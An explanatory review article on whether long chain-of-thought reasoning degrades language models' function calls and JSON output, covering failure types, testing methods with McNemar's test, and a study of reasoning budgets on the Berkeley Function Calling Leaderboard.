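# Does long chain-of-thought reasoning make language models worse at precise structured output?

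## What long reasoning and structured output are

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Since late 2024, AI companies have released models that use this loop to write out long reasoning before they answer, which helps a great deal on hard mathematics and programming. Much everyday use instead requires structured output, which is a short, exact piece of text that another program has to read, such as a customer record in JSON (a common notation for labelled data), a code from a fixed list, or an instruction to a booking system. Whether long reasoning makes structured output worse is a separate question from whether it helps with mathematics, and people who ask the first question often mean different things by it.

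### Reasoning first, then the answer

The working-out is called a chain of thought. Most models will write one if the prompt asks for it. A reasoning model is trained to write a long one unprompted, while a standard model is trained to follow instructions and answers directly. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. As a technical term, it means only that the model outputs intermediate text that works through the task step by step.

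DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025, is an example of how models learn to reason at length. During training, the model attempted mathematics and coding problems, a checker marked the final answers right or wrong, and the training made successful kinds of response more likely. Raschka points out that only the answer and its format earned a reward, not the chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompt for an early version of the model asked for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, a much narrower requirement than following a customer's data format. The paper also compares R1's output with that of GPT-4o, a standard model, on a simple mathematics problem. GPT-4o follows one approach and stops, while R1 tries several and keeps rechecking them.

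The chain of thought affects the answer because of how generation works. At each step, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, set out, the visible context is the prompt plus everything the model has generated so far. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the difference as a matter of sampling, with r for the reasoning and x for the answer:

- direct answer: x ~ p(x | prompt)
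- reasoning first: r ~ p(r | prompt), then x ~ p(x | r, prompt)

The reasoning becomes part of the input to the answer, so a correct intermediate result makes the right answer more likely, and a wrong or irrelevant one can make it less likely. But the answer doesn't have to agree with the reasoning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which the final output contradicts the reasoning just before it.

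### How a function call reaches a program

A function call, or tool call, is structured output that names a function and gives its arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the sequence. The application sends the user's request with a description of each available function, including a schema, a formal statement of which fields the arguments must have and which values they may take. OpenAI's system inserts these descriptions into the system message, the standing instructions at the head of the prompt, where they take up tokens like any other text. The model generates its output, and the application receives a function name with arguments encoded as JSON. The application's own code, not the model, then decodes the arguments, runs the function and returns the result.

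A parser finds the call in the model's text and turns it into data for that code. A validator can then check the data against the schema. Commercial services hide the parser, but anyone who runs an open model has to choose one. *Tool Calling*, from the documentation for the widely used model-serving program vLLM, warns that in vLLM's "auto" mode the model generates freely, so the arguments the parser extracts may be malformed or not match the schema. The parser also has to suit the model. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* lists model families that write calls as JSON between tags, others that use XML, and a few that use their own notation.

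Hugging Face's *Response Parsing* notes that some recent models output both a chain of thought and tool calls, which software must then separate. If a tool call becomes unreadable only when the model reasons, the cause may therefore be an error in the parser rather than a flaw in the reasoning.

### One booking and five ways to get it wrong

Suppose a restaurant's assistant receives the request "book a table for four on Friday at seven". The application offers this function:

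```json
{
  "name": "book_table",
  "description": "Reserve a table at the restaurant.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "party_size": {"type": "integer"},
      "day": {"type": "string",
              "enum": ["Mon", "Tue", "Wed", "Thu", "Fri", "Sat", "Sun"]},
      "time": {"type": "string", "description": "24-hour clock, e.g. 18:30"}
    },
    "required": ["party_size", "day", "time"],
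    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The line that begins with "enum" restricts the day to seven spellings, and the last setting forbids any field that the schema does not list. The application also offers a second function, `join_waitlist`, which takes the same three arguments. The correct call is:

```json
{"name": "book_table",
 "arguments": {"party_size": 4, "day": "Fri", "time": "19:00"}}
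```

Even here the model cannot just copy "seven" from the request. It has to write 19:00, because people book restaurants for dinner far more often than for seven in the morning. Working out argument values from a request is called parameter synthesis, and it is the part of this task where a little reasoning might plausibly help.

| What goes wrong | What the model writes | What follows | Term |
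|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable text | The correct call with its closing brackets missing | The parser finds no call | Parse failure |
| Invented extra field | The correct call plus `"seating": "window"` | The validator rejects it | Schema violation |
| Function that does not exist | `reserve_restaurant` with the right arguments | The application has nothing to run | Tool hallucination |
| Wrong but available function | `join_waitlist` with the right arguments | The party goes on a waiting list | Content error |
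| Wrong argument value | `book_table` with `"time": "07:00"` | The party gets a table for breakfast | Content error |

Missing brackets, a stray field and an unknown function all raise an error, and the application can ask the model to try again. The calls for the waiting list and the breakfast table raise no error because they fit the schema, so the restaurant discovers the mistake only when four people arrive on Friday evening.

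Researchers therefore need an answer key to count content errors. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) used tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test set, in which the model must choose among two to four candidate functions and fill in the arguments. Qi compared each call with a list of acceptable values and sorted the failures into unreadable JSON, functions outside the candidate set, wrong choices from that set, and wrong arguments. There was no separate category for extra fields.

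Tool hallucination includes more than inventing tool names. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) also counts using an available tool that cannot do the job, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In the restaurant example, calling `join_waitlist` to make a booking is a content error if `book_table` is also available. If `join_waitlist` were the only tool available, the same call would be a tool hallucination.

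At each step of generation, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a given grammar or schema. It can ensure that brackets are closed and prevent stray fields, but it can still allow a wrong value, such as 07:00 instead of 19:00, because both are valid strings.

### Four comparisons that look alike

A claim that reasoning helps or hurts structured output may rest on any of four experiments, and they do not measure the same thing.

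Comparing prompted reasoning with direct answers means running the same model with and without an instruction to reason step by step, as Li and colleagues did. Any difference comes from the added instruction and the text the model writes in response, since the model's training is the same in both runs.

Comparing a reasoning model with a standard one means comparing two different models. Li and colleagues also made this comparison, for instance between DeepSeek-R1 and its standard counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and cautioned that such pairs are "not fully controlled" because the reasoning model may have gone through other training stages. A gap between the two could therefore come from the chain of thought or from any other effect of that extra training.

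Many newer models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the chain of thought on or off, and comparing the two settings within one model removes this objection. Yin and colleagues wrote requests for 296 tools and then withheld the tool each request needed. When no tools were available, the standard model Qwen2.5-7B hallucinated one in 34.8% of cases, and a reasoning counterpart trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did so in 74.3%. Turning on thinking in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, raised the rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four requests. When an irrelevant tool was available, turning on thinking raised the rate more, from 36.2% to 56.8%. The reasoning version hallucinated more often in every comparison, but the forty-point gap between the two older models greatly overstates the effect of a thinking mode.

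A comparison of long and short reasoning uses two runs that both reason but have different reasoning budgets, meaning the number of tokens the model may spend on its chain of thought. Qi found that one small model made better function calls with a very short chain of thought than with none, and worse ones with a long chain than with none. A test of prompted reasoning on that model could therefore have found either a benefit or a harm, depending on the budget. How the length is limited may also matter. Qi cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens, while Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 struggled to keep to a budget that was only stated in the prompt. Commercial models now offer a choice of effort levels. Raschka counts five or six for each size of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

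The results about thinking modes and reasoning length can help someone choose settings for a model they already have. Comparisons between reasoning models and standard ones are useful for deciding which model to buy, but they are weak evidence about what the chain of thought does.

### Two directions of harm

Reasoning and format can also damage each other in either direction, and the remedies are nearly opposite.

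Reasoning can both break and improve the format of a model's output. Li and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 test items and found outputs in which reasoning had led to seemingly helpful additions that broke a rule, such as an explanation attached to a reply that should have contained only a quotation, or commas where the instructions forbade them. Even one extra sentence in the wrong place may cause a parser to fail. They also found that reasoning often helped with structural requirements, including producing valid JSON.

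A required format can also make the reasoning worse. A model that must put its whole response into JSON has to keep the brackets matched while it solves the problem. Lee and colleagues call the resulting loss the format tax and define it as performance in free text minus performance in the required format, so a positive number means the format did harm. The loss does not always occur. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested several models on hard competition mathematics with and without a demanding JSON schema. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same either way, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored much lower with the schema. Fan's explanation is that the format does little harm until the task brings a model close to its limits.

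A model may do poorly on a JSON task because long reasoning disrupts its formatting or because the required format disrupts its reasoning. Shortening the reasoning or turning it off is the natural response to the first problem, but it would worsen the second, where the model needs more room to reason before the format applies. A tester can't tell from a poor score which problem is occurring, and has to vary the reasoning while keeping the format fixed, or vary the format while keeping the reasoning fixed.

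### Overthinking

The suspicion that long reasoning might harm simple tasks grew out of work on overthinking, which is reasoning that continues after it has stopped being useful. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, found that reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens as conventional ones on the sum in the title, and one model produced thirteen separate solutions to it. Across three sets of mathematics problems, the first solution was already right in more than 92% of the responses that contained a right answer. The models also went through more rounds of solution on easy problems than on hard ones. A table booking is similarly easy, so long reasoning has little to add and many chances to replace a right value with a wrong one. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied overthinking in agents, which are models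 that act through tools. Reasoning models scored higher on their overthinking scale than standard ones (3.5 against 2.2 on average), and performance fell as the score rose. This is a correlation, and harder tasks might produce both the long reasoning and the failure.

Unnecessary reasoning does not necessarily make answers worse, however. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, found that thinking modes were five to twenty times slower than non-thinking modes on simple queries, for little or no gain. The large model Qwen3-235B still improved with thinking, from 97.4% to 100% accuracy on the easiest arithmetic and from 74.8% to 91.5% on somewhat harder school problems.

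Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish "verbose" overthinking, in which a model reaches the right answer and keeps it, from "harmful" overthinking, in which it later loses that answer. To tell them apart, they cut each chain of thought at every line break and forced an answer from each partial text. Working mostly with models that take images as well as text, they found harmful overthinking in 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of open ones. So many cuts give a model many chances to hit the right answer by luck, which would inflate both figures. But lucky answers should be more common in multiple choice, where the rate was lower. By analogy, long reasoning might do less harm when the model picks a code from a short list than when it has to compose an argument value. None of their benchmarks contained a function call, so the analogy is untested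 there.

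## Testing whether reasoning damages an output

Suppose the restaurant has kept 200 past booking requests, and someone has written out the correct call for each. To find out whether reasoning harms the calls, a tester runs one model over all 200 requests twice, once with thinking on and once with it off. The prompt, schema, sampling settings, token limit and parser stay the same. The tester then records separately whether the parser could read each reply, whether the reply fits the schema, whether it names the right function and whether the argument values are right, and counts the requests whose result changed between the two runs.

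The arithmetic in these tests is easy. Most mistakes come from the software around the model, which can produce a convincing drop in accuracy even when the model's calls are correct.

### Making the two runs comparable

The tester should set the thinking mode explicitly in both runs, because defaults differ between models. Qwen3.5 opens a thinking block by default and Gemma 4 does not, according to *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text. The study set the mode on every run and used the same 8,192-token limit and parser throughout. It also left constrained decoding off, since a grammar for the answer would have blocked the thinking text.

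Switching off a model's thinking mode may not stop it from reasoning, so the non-thinking run needs checking too. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched off the thinking mode in several models and looked for reasoning in the visible replies. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned openly in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Comparing such a run with a thinking run only compares two kinds of reasoning. The visible reasoning may also break the parser, which would lower the non-thinking run's score and make the thinking run look better than it is. Instructing models to give only the answer is an imperfect fix. Across five models, it raised the share of answer-only replies to open-ended questions from near zero to roughly 40%, but it cut accuracy by about 15 points.

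*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a study of the software that runs AI agents, used a stricter method to turn off reasoning in an open model. The server closed the thinking block before generation began and banned the token that opens a new one. A model can still reason in ordinary text, so the tester has to read a sample of replies to check for this.

Results also vary from run to run. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) ran the same 541 prompts with thinking on and off, removed the thinking blocks before scoring, and repeated the comparison with two other random seeds. The score gap between the two settings varied by at most 0.55 points. That variation is small, but a one-point gap on a similar set of prompts would still be weak evidence that thinking affects the output.

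### Counting the requests that change

The numbers in this example are invented. The model gets 140 of the 200 calls right with thinking off and 122 with thinking on, so accuracy falls from 70% to 61%.

| | Right with thinking on | Wrong with thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with thinking off** | 110 | 30 |
| **Wrong with thinking off** | 12 | 48 |

In 158 requests the result was the same both times, and these tell us nothing about which setting is better. If thinking made no difference, the other 42 should split roughly evenly, about 21 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b for the requests that went from right to wrong and c for those that went from wrong to right, the formula, as *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives it, is:

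χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

A chi-square statistic of 7.7 with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.0055. If thinking had no effect, a split at least this uneven would turn up about once in 180 such tests.

The test has two common variants. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it, which here gives 6.9 and a p-value of about 0.009. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish model, computes the p-value exactly, as for 42 tosses of a fair coin, which gives about 0.008. The exact version is safer when only a few requests change.

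Pairing the results accounts for some requests being harder than others. If the tester treated 140 and 122 as scores on two unrelated sets of 200 requests, the p-value would rise to about 0.06. The p-value also depends on how many requests changed in each direction. If 60 requests had gone from right to wrong and 42 from wrong to right, accuracy would still have fallen 9 points, from 70% to 61%, but the statistic would be only 3.2 and the p-value about 0.07.

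The size of the harm can be uncertain even when the p-value is small. In the original example, a rough 95% interval for the fall runs from 3 to 15 points. The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, so five rewordings of one booking should not count as five requests.

### Correct calls that the parser rejects

A significant fall in accuracy may still have nothing to do with the model's choices. Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action in Arabic*, trained a very small model, with 270 million parameters, to write a block of reasoning before each function call. On 240 test requests it named the right function 99.2% of the time. Strict validators nevertheless classed many of its replies as parse failures, because they expected the call to come first and found thinking text there. (The high score is not evidence that reasoning helped. The version without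 reasoning had different training, and its main results came from a different and much larger set of requests.)

The effect on a comparison can be large. Suppose 24 of the restaurant's 30 lost calls turn out to be correct calls with thinking text in front. Once the tester fixes the parser, thinking loses 6 calls and gains 12, so it appears to help slightly, though the difference is too small to be sure of. A restaurant that uses the old parser would still lose all 30 calls, but the remedy is to change the parser, because turning thinking off would give up the 12 gains.

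The tester should therefore score each reply both as the live parser would read it and with the thinking text removed. If few or no replies fail to parse, parsing failures don't explain a lower score. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), for example, one model did worse with thinking on even though the parse error rate was zero.

Code fences cause similar trouble without any reasoning. A fence is a line of three backticks that models often put before and after a piece of code. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, asked nine OpenAI and Anthropic models for JSON that matched a schema and told them not to use fences. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, and Verma sorted them by the first problem that a program would meet:

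| Problem | Failures | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence around the JSON | 681 | Parse failure |
| Field too long or too short | 263 | Schema violation |
| Identifier that breaks the required pattern | 126 | Schema violation |
| Copy of the schema instead of data | 38 | Schema violation |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | Parse failure |
| Value outside a fixed list | 8 | Schema violation |
| Other unreadable output | 1 | Parse failure |

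Verma then removed the fences from the 681 fenced failures and validated them again. Only 48.0% passed. Nearly all the others broke a length limit, which the first validation had not detected because parsing failed at the fence. The overall pass rate mostly reflects Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced 640 of the 681 failures. Its pass rate was 45.3%, compared with 90.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Verma did not compare reasoning settings, so the study does not show whether thinking makes any of these failures more or less common. It does show how giving each reply only one label can distort a comparison. When a new prompt included examples of correct and incorrect formatting, Haiku's rate of fenced replies fell from 49.0% to 25.0%, while its rate of length violations seemed to rise from 14.4% to 22.7%. After Verma also counted length violations in fenced replies, the length violation rate was 37.8%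 with the old prompt and 36.9% with the new one. Thinking could cause a similar false increase if it removed fences and exposed errors that were already there.

### Replies that run out of tokens

One failure Verma recorded was an empty reply from Claude Sonnet 5 that had used 4,096 tokens, exactly the limit. Verma's table lists it as unreadable output, though the model had probably run out of tokens before it wrote any JSON. Verma could not be certain because the log did not include the stop reason, a code for why generation ended, which testers should always record.

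Under the same token limit, a model is much more likely to be cut off with reasoning on than with it off. In *SEER*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested open models on programming problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens. On one set of 378 problems, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs solved 335 with reasoning off and 333 with it on. Truncation alone could explain this small loss, since 28 replies hit the limit with reasoning on and none did with it off.

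A token limit that is too low can also make reasoning look better than it is. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model usually recommended walking. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it gave this wrong answer less often when thinking was on. Jo read the replies and found that 31 had stopped mid-thinking, so they contained no answer to count as wrong. At 4,096 tokens, no reply hit the limit and the apparent benefit disappeared. If Jo had counted right answers instead of wrong ones, the truncation could only have made thinking look worse.

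A short trial can show whether a token limit is high enough. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) used 300 questions to check whether at least 90% of chains finished within 2,048 tokens, and no combination of model and task passed. The study kept that limit anyway, and in one later test more than a third of the chains reached it. It presents its thinking-mode comparison as only descriptive because the results reflect both answer quality and how often chains were cut off.

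The safest course is to raise the output limit until nearly every reply finishes, and to report separately how many did not. Leaving truncated replies out of the accuracy figure is risky, because they may come mostly from the hardest requests. If the tester leaves one out, the other run's reply to the same request has to be left out too.

Some replies will never finish, even with a higher limit. Huang and colleagues found that 86.4% of 3,298 truncated replies were stuck repeating the same text. If the restaurant's live system has the same limit as the test, the tester should count a reply that never reaches the call as a real failure.

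### Long chains and hard requests

It is tempting to skip the second run and simply check whether replies with longer chains are wrong more often. They usually are, but this is weak evidence of harm, because hard problems produce both long chains and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B on three sets of programming problems illustrate the difficulty:

| Problem set | Solved, reasoning off | Solved, reasoning on | Average chain, in tokens |
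|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 84.8% | 89.0% | 3,604 |
| MBPP-Sanitized | 82.0% | 84.1% | 3,663 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.6% | 61.6% | 9,185 |

Reasoning helped far more on LiveCodeBench than on the easier sets, with a gain of 21 points. The chains were also longest there and the model failed most often, so looking only at the runs with reasoning on could wrongly suggest that long chains were making the answers worse.

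Huang and colleagues also held difficulty fixed by having each of three models answer a single problem 10,000 times. Failed replies still tended to be longer. For the smallest model, the median chain was 9,489 tokens in failed replies and 8,296 in successful ones. The difficulty of the problem can't explain this gap, but it's still unclear whether length causes failure or failure causes length. A model that makes an early mistake may write more as a result, and a reply stuck in a loop is both very long and certain to fail. Huang and colleagues present the result as a single-case study. To learn whether length causes failures, a tester has to control it, for instance by stopping the chain after a fixed number of tokens, as Qi did.

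### Valid JSON with wrong values

Even with a good parser and a generous limit, one combined score can hide whether reasoning changed the output's format or its values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models passages of text with a question and a schema, and checked the resulting JSON against an answer key. On 5,000 text records, 99.9% of GPT-5.4's replies fitted the schema, but only 82.5% of its values were right. (Both figures give more weight to complex schemas.) In a separate test on meeting transcripts, a model gave the age range of a product's customers as "25 to 35" instead of "15 to 35 years", an error that would pass schema validation.

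Mixing the two measures can also make values look worse than they are. Singh and colleagues give a reply zero for its values if it fails the schema. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored 69.3% on values, 13 points below GPT-5.4, but only 85.8% of its replies fitted the schema. Dividing 69.3 by 85.8 suggests that about 81% of the values were right in the replies that did fit, compared with about 83% for GPT-5.4. This is approximate, because the benchmark also gives zero to replies whose structure differs too much from the answer key. Still, most of the gap seems to come from unusable replies.

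Some of those may have been truncated, because the limit was 2,048 tokens and Huang and colleagues list GPT-OSS-20B among the models whose reasoning cannot be turned off. Singh and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever they could, so their results provide little evidence about how reasoning affects output values.

If thinking causes more schema violations, scoring that counts invalid output as wrong will show a fall in value accuracy even when every value is right. The tester should report value accuracy for all requests, and again for only those where the runs with and without thinking both produced valid output. The second figure comes closer to measuring the effect on the values, but it leaves out requests that either run failed to format, which may be the harder ones.

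Before looking at the results, the tester also has to decide which differences from the answer key count as errors. In a worked example from Singh and colleagues, a model gives a film director's nationality as "United States" and is marked wrong because the key has "American". If reasoning only changes a model's wording, a tester who uses exact matching will count the change as harm. *SmartIntent* (2026), a system that turns spoken-style requests into commands for household devices, tolerates small differences, such as half a degree for a temperature. For the restaurant, "19:00" and "7 pm" mean the same thing to a person, but the booking program may accept only one.

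## How long to reason before a single function call

In April 2026, Qi tested how reasoning length affects three small standard models. Each model answered the same 200 requests with six reasoning budgets, from 0 to 512 tokens. All three did best with a budget of 32 tokens, and two did far worse with 256 tokens than with no reasoning. It is less clear that the reasoning itself caused the decline, because those two models kept writing until the test script cut them off.

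### The budget sweep

The requests come from the Multiple split of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which pairs each request with a few candidate functions. Qi tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion.

In runs with reasoning, the model first received a prompt to think step by step within a stated token budget, and the script cut the text off at that limit, even mid-sentence. The script then added a line introducing the JSON function call, and the model had a separate 256 tokens to write the call. With a budget of 0, the model instead received a prompt to write the JSON immediately. The models always chose the most probable next token.

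| Reasoning budget, in tokens | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 40.5% | 29.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 36.0% | 74.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 66.5% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 14.0% | 57.5% |

The large changes in accuracy are very unlikely to be due to chance. When the 1.5B model went from no reasoning to 32 tokens, 60 requests changed from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. McNemar's formula gives 40² / 80 = 20, and a value that large would be very rare if the reasoning made no difference. The drop in accuracy between 32 and 256 tokens is also statistically significant for all three models.

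The direct-answer scores are suspiciously low, though. The 7B model scored lower than the 1.5B model, and Phi-3-mini, which scored best at every other budget, scored worst here. Something in the direct-answer prompt other than the lack of reasoning may have lowered the larger models' scores. A run with the two-phase prompt and an empty reasoning section would have separated the two effects. If the prompt did lower the scores, brief reasoning helps less than the table suggests. Phi-3-mini never fell below its no-reasoning score, but that score was so low that this isn't very reassuring.

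### Readable calls to the wrong function

Qi sorted all the failures of the 1.5B model. The last column below is calculated from Qi's figures and shows the share of argument errors among calls that named the right function.

| Budget | Correct | Nonexistent function | Wrong available function | Wrong arguments | Unreadable | Argument errors, right function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 3.0% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 3.0% | 31% |
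| 32 | 64.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 33% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 40% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 29.0% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 28.0% | 27.5% | 1.5% | 52% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% | 23.5% | 1.5% | 51% |

Long reasoning hardly affected whether the JSON was readable. With 256 tokens of reasoning, only three of the 200 outputs were unreadable, so a tool that only repaired brackets could have fixed at most three calls. In contrast, 36 outputs named a function that did not exist, and 56 named the wrong function from the list.

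Brief reasoning helped almost entirely because the model chose the right function more often. It chose the wrong function from those available in 30.5% of cases without reasoning and in 1.5% with 32 tokens of reasoning. In one 32-token trace, the model wrote that it could use Heron's formula to find the area of a triangle from its three sides, then called the function with Heron in its name.

Parameter synthesis needs the extra column because the raw figures are misleading. Wrong arguments rose from 19.5% of all outputs without reasoning to 32.0% with 32 tokens (the paper's text describes this as a decrease, but its table shows an increase). However, an output is counted as having wrong arguments only if it calls the right function, and far more outputs did so with 32 tokens. The fair measure is the share of calls to the right function that had wrong arguments. That share was 31% (19.5 /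 63.5) without reasoning, 33% (32 / 96) with 32 tokens and 52% (27.5 / 52.5) with 256. Brief reasoning therefore did not visibly improve this model's argument values.

These percentages cover different sets of requests: 127 with no reasoning, 192 with 32 tokens of reasoning and 105 with 256 tokens. The rise to 52% understates the damage to parameter synthesis if those 105 requests were easier than average, and overstates it if they were harder.

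The 7B model chose a wrong available function in 16.0% of its direct answers and almost never invented one, so about 43% of the answers must have had wrong arguments or been unreadable. With 32 tokens of reasoning, that share fell to roughly 17%. The published figures don't separate these two errors for this model, but better function choice accounts for less than half of its 42-point gain. Qi's explanation that brief reasoning helps a model pick the function fits the smaller model better.

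### How few tokens are enough

For each request, Qi also looked for the smallest budget that gave a correct call from the 1.5B model. The model solved 167 of the 200 requests with at least one budget:

| Smallest budget that worked | Requests | Share of the 167 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 52.7% |
| 32 | 60 | 35.9% |
| 64 | 10 | 6.0% |
| 128 | 6 | 3.6% |
| 256 | 1 | 0.6% |
| 512 | 2 | 1.2% |

So 88.6% of the solvable requests needed at most 32 tokens, and the average was 27.6. Only three requests needed 256 or more.

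This result relies on hindsight. A request counted as solvable if any of its six attempts succeeded, so the total of 167 includes some lucky calls. Exceeding a sufficient budget can also cause errors. Of the 88 requests that the model solved directly, it got 20 wrong with 32 tokens. Always using 32 tokens solved 64.0% of all requests. Choosing perfectly between 0 and 32 for each request would have solved 74.0%, but the signal Qi tried for making this choice did no better than always using 32.

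A finer sweep of reasoning lengths on 100 requests suggests that even 32 tokens may be more than the 1.5B model needs. It scored 41% with no reasoning, 68% with 8 tokens, 69% with 16, 61% with 24 and 63% with 32. On the full set of 200 requests, the 1.5B model scored 71.5% with 16 tokens and the 7B model scored 84.5% with the same number.

Qi concludes that the best budget is 8 to 16 tokens. The evidence for preferring 16 tokens over 32 is weak, because the gap for the 1.5B model is six requests in the smaller sample and 15 in the larger one, and for the 7B model it is only four. Any brief budget beats answering directly by a much larger margin. But eight tokens are only half a sentence, too little to work anything out. Perhaps starting to restate the problem is enough to make the right function more likely, or perhaps the two-phase prompt accounts for part of the gain.

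### Run-on text as a rival explanation

Qi attributes the collapse at long budgets to worse reasoning. Another possibility is that the models finished reasoning early and filled the rest of the budget with something else. Both Qwen models used the full budget in every run, but a request for one function call doesn't take 512 tokens to think through. Any filler would have come immediately before the answer.

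In two of the published failures, the model seems to have moved on to an invented exercise and answered that, rather than reasoned badly about the original question. With 32 tokens, the 1.5B model matched a physics question to a function for calculating displacement. With 256 tokens, it called `find_max_value`, which did not exist. For a question about the weather, it went from the right function to `photosynthesis.process`, which an invented exercise would explain more easily than bad reasoning about a forecast. In a separate test with 32 tokens of reasoning, a published trace shows the 7B model breaking off while writing the arguments and beginning a new request from an imaginary user. The 7B model did therefore sometimes invent requests, but the trace doesn't show how often this happened at 256 tokens.

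Another result counts against the idea that long reasoning makes models choose the wrong function. When Qi's code restricted the 1.5B model to real function names after 256 tokens of reasoning, the model never chose the wrong function, and its accuracy rose from 25.0% to 58.0%. The 7B model reached only 33.5% with the same restriction, so the long reasoning also made its function arguments less accurate.

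Qi anticipated part of this objection and offers three replies.

The first is a reminder test on 100 requests. Qi repeated the JSON instruction just before the answer, so that the length of the reasoning no longer affected the distance between them. With the reminder, the 1.5B model's score rose from 63% to 75% at 32 tokens of reasoning but fell from 22% to 15% at 256. Qi rightly infers that the model had not simply lost track of the required format, but the error table had already made that explanation unlikely, since nearly all the outputs were readable. Repeating the user's request would be a better test, because a reminder of the format alone would not have corrected a model that had switched to another exercise.

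Phi-3-mini, which has a different architecture, also peaked at 32 tokens, so a quirk of the Qwen family is an unlikely cause of the early peak. With a budget of 256 tokens, Phi-3-mini stopped by itself in 68.0% of runs and used 184 tokens on average. Qi attributes its milder decline to this, as one would expect if run-on text did the harm. When the budget doubled to 512, the share of runs that stopped early barely changed, to 68.5%, but accuracy fell by another 9 points. If the model stopped early on mostly the same requests both times, most of the extra loss came from the third of runs that kept going. Splitting the accuracy figures by whether the model stopped early would help to check this, although the model may also run on more often when requests are harder.

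Lastly, Qi mistakenly argues that the script could not have pushed the Qwen models past a natural stopping point, since they had none. A model that never stops will write past the end of its useful reasoning whenever the budget is larger than it needs, so the stopping rate of zero makes run-on text more likely. To find out how often this happened, someone would have to read the 256-token texts and count those that stray from the original request. That is possible only for the 1.5B model, because Qi kept just the first 300 characters of the 7B model's outputs.

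Some evidence that longer reasoning does harm comes from *ToolRL*, in which Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason between tags and then call tools, with rewards for correct calls. When they added a reward for longer reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on the leaderboard fell from 46.2% to 33.2%. Run-on text is a less obvious explanation for this drop because the model learned to write more before closing its reasoning, instead of filling a fixed space. However, the reward for length also competed with the reward for correct calls during training, so the drop may partly reflect what the model learned and not only how long it reasoned.

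*When More Is Less*, a study of chain-of-thought length in general, found that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that the best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. Choosing among four functions is easy, so an early peak is not surprising. But this pattern does not explain why accuracy falls below the score for no reasoning, which is the part of Qi's result that most needs explaining.

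### The same split with reasoning models

Qi did not test reasoning models and notes that their best budget may be well above 32 tokens. The closest comparison is in *ThinkBrake*, where Oh, Song and colleagues (2025) had already run Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on the Multiple split. The model made 95.5% of the calls correctly after an average of 985 thinking tokens. When they closed the thinking block as soon as it opened, it made 98.0% correctly.

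In direction this agrees with Qi, but the loss is 2.5 points, or about five requests in 200. The measurement itself is less stable than that: a later version of the paper gives the same model 90.5% on this split with thinking. That version also tests five other models on the split:

| Model | Average thinking tokens | With thinking | Thinking block closed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 744 | 92.0% | 89.5% |
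| Qwen3-14B | 725 | 93.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 750 | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 1,480 | 88.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 959 | 61.0% | 23.5% |

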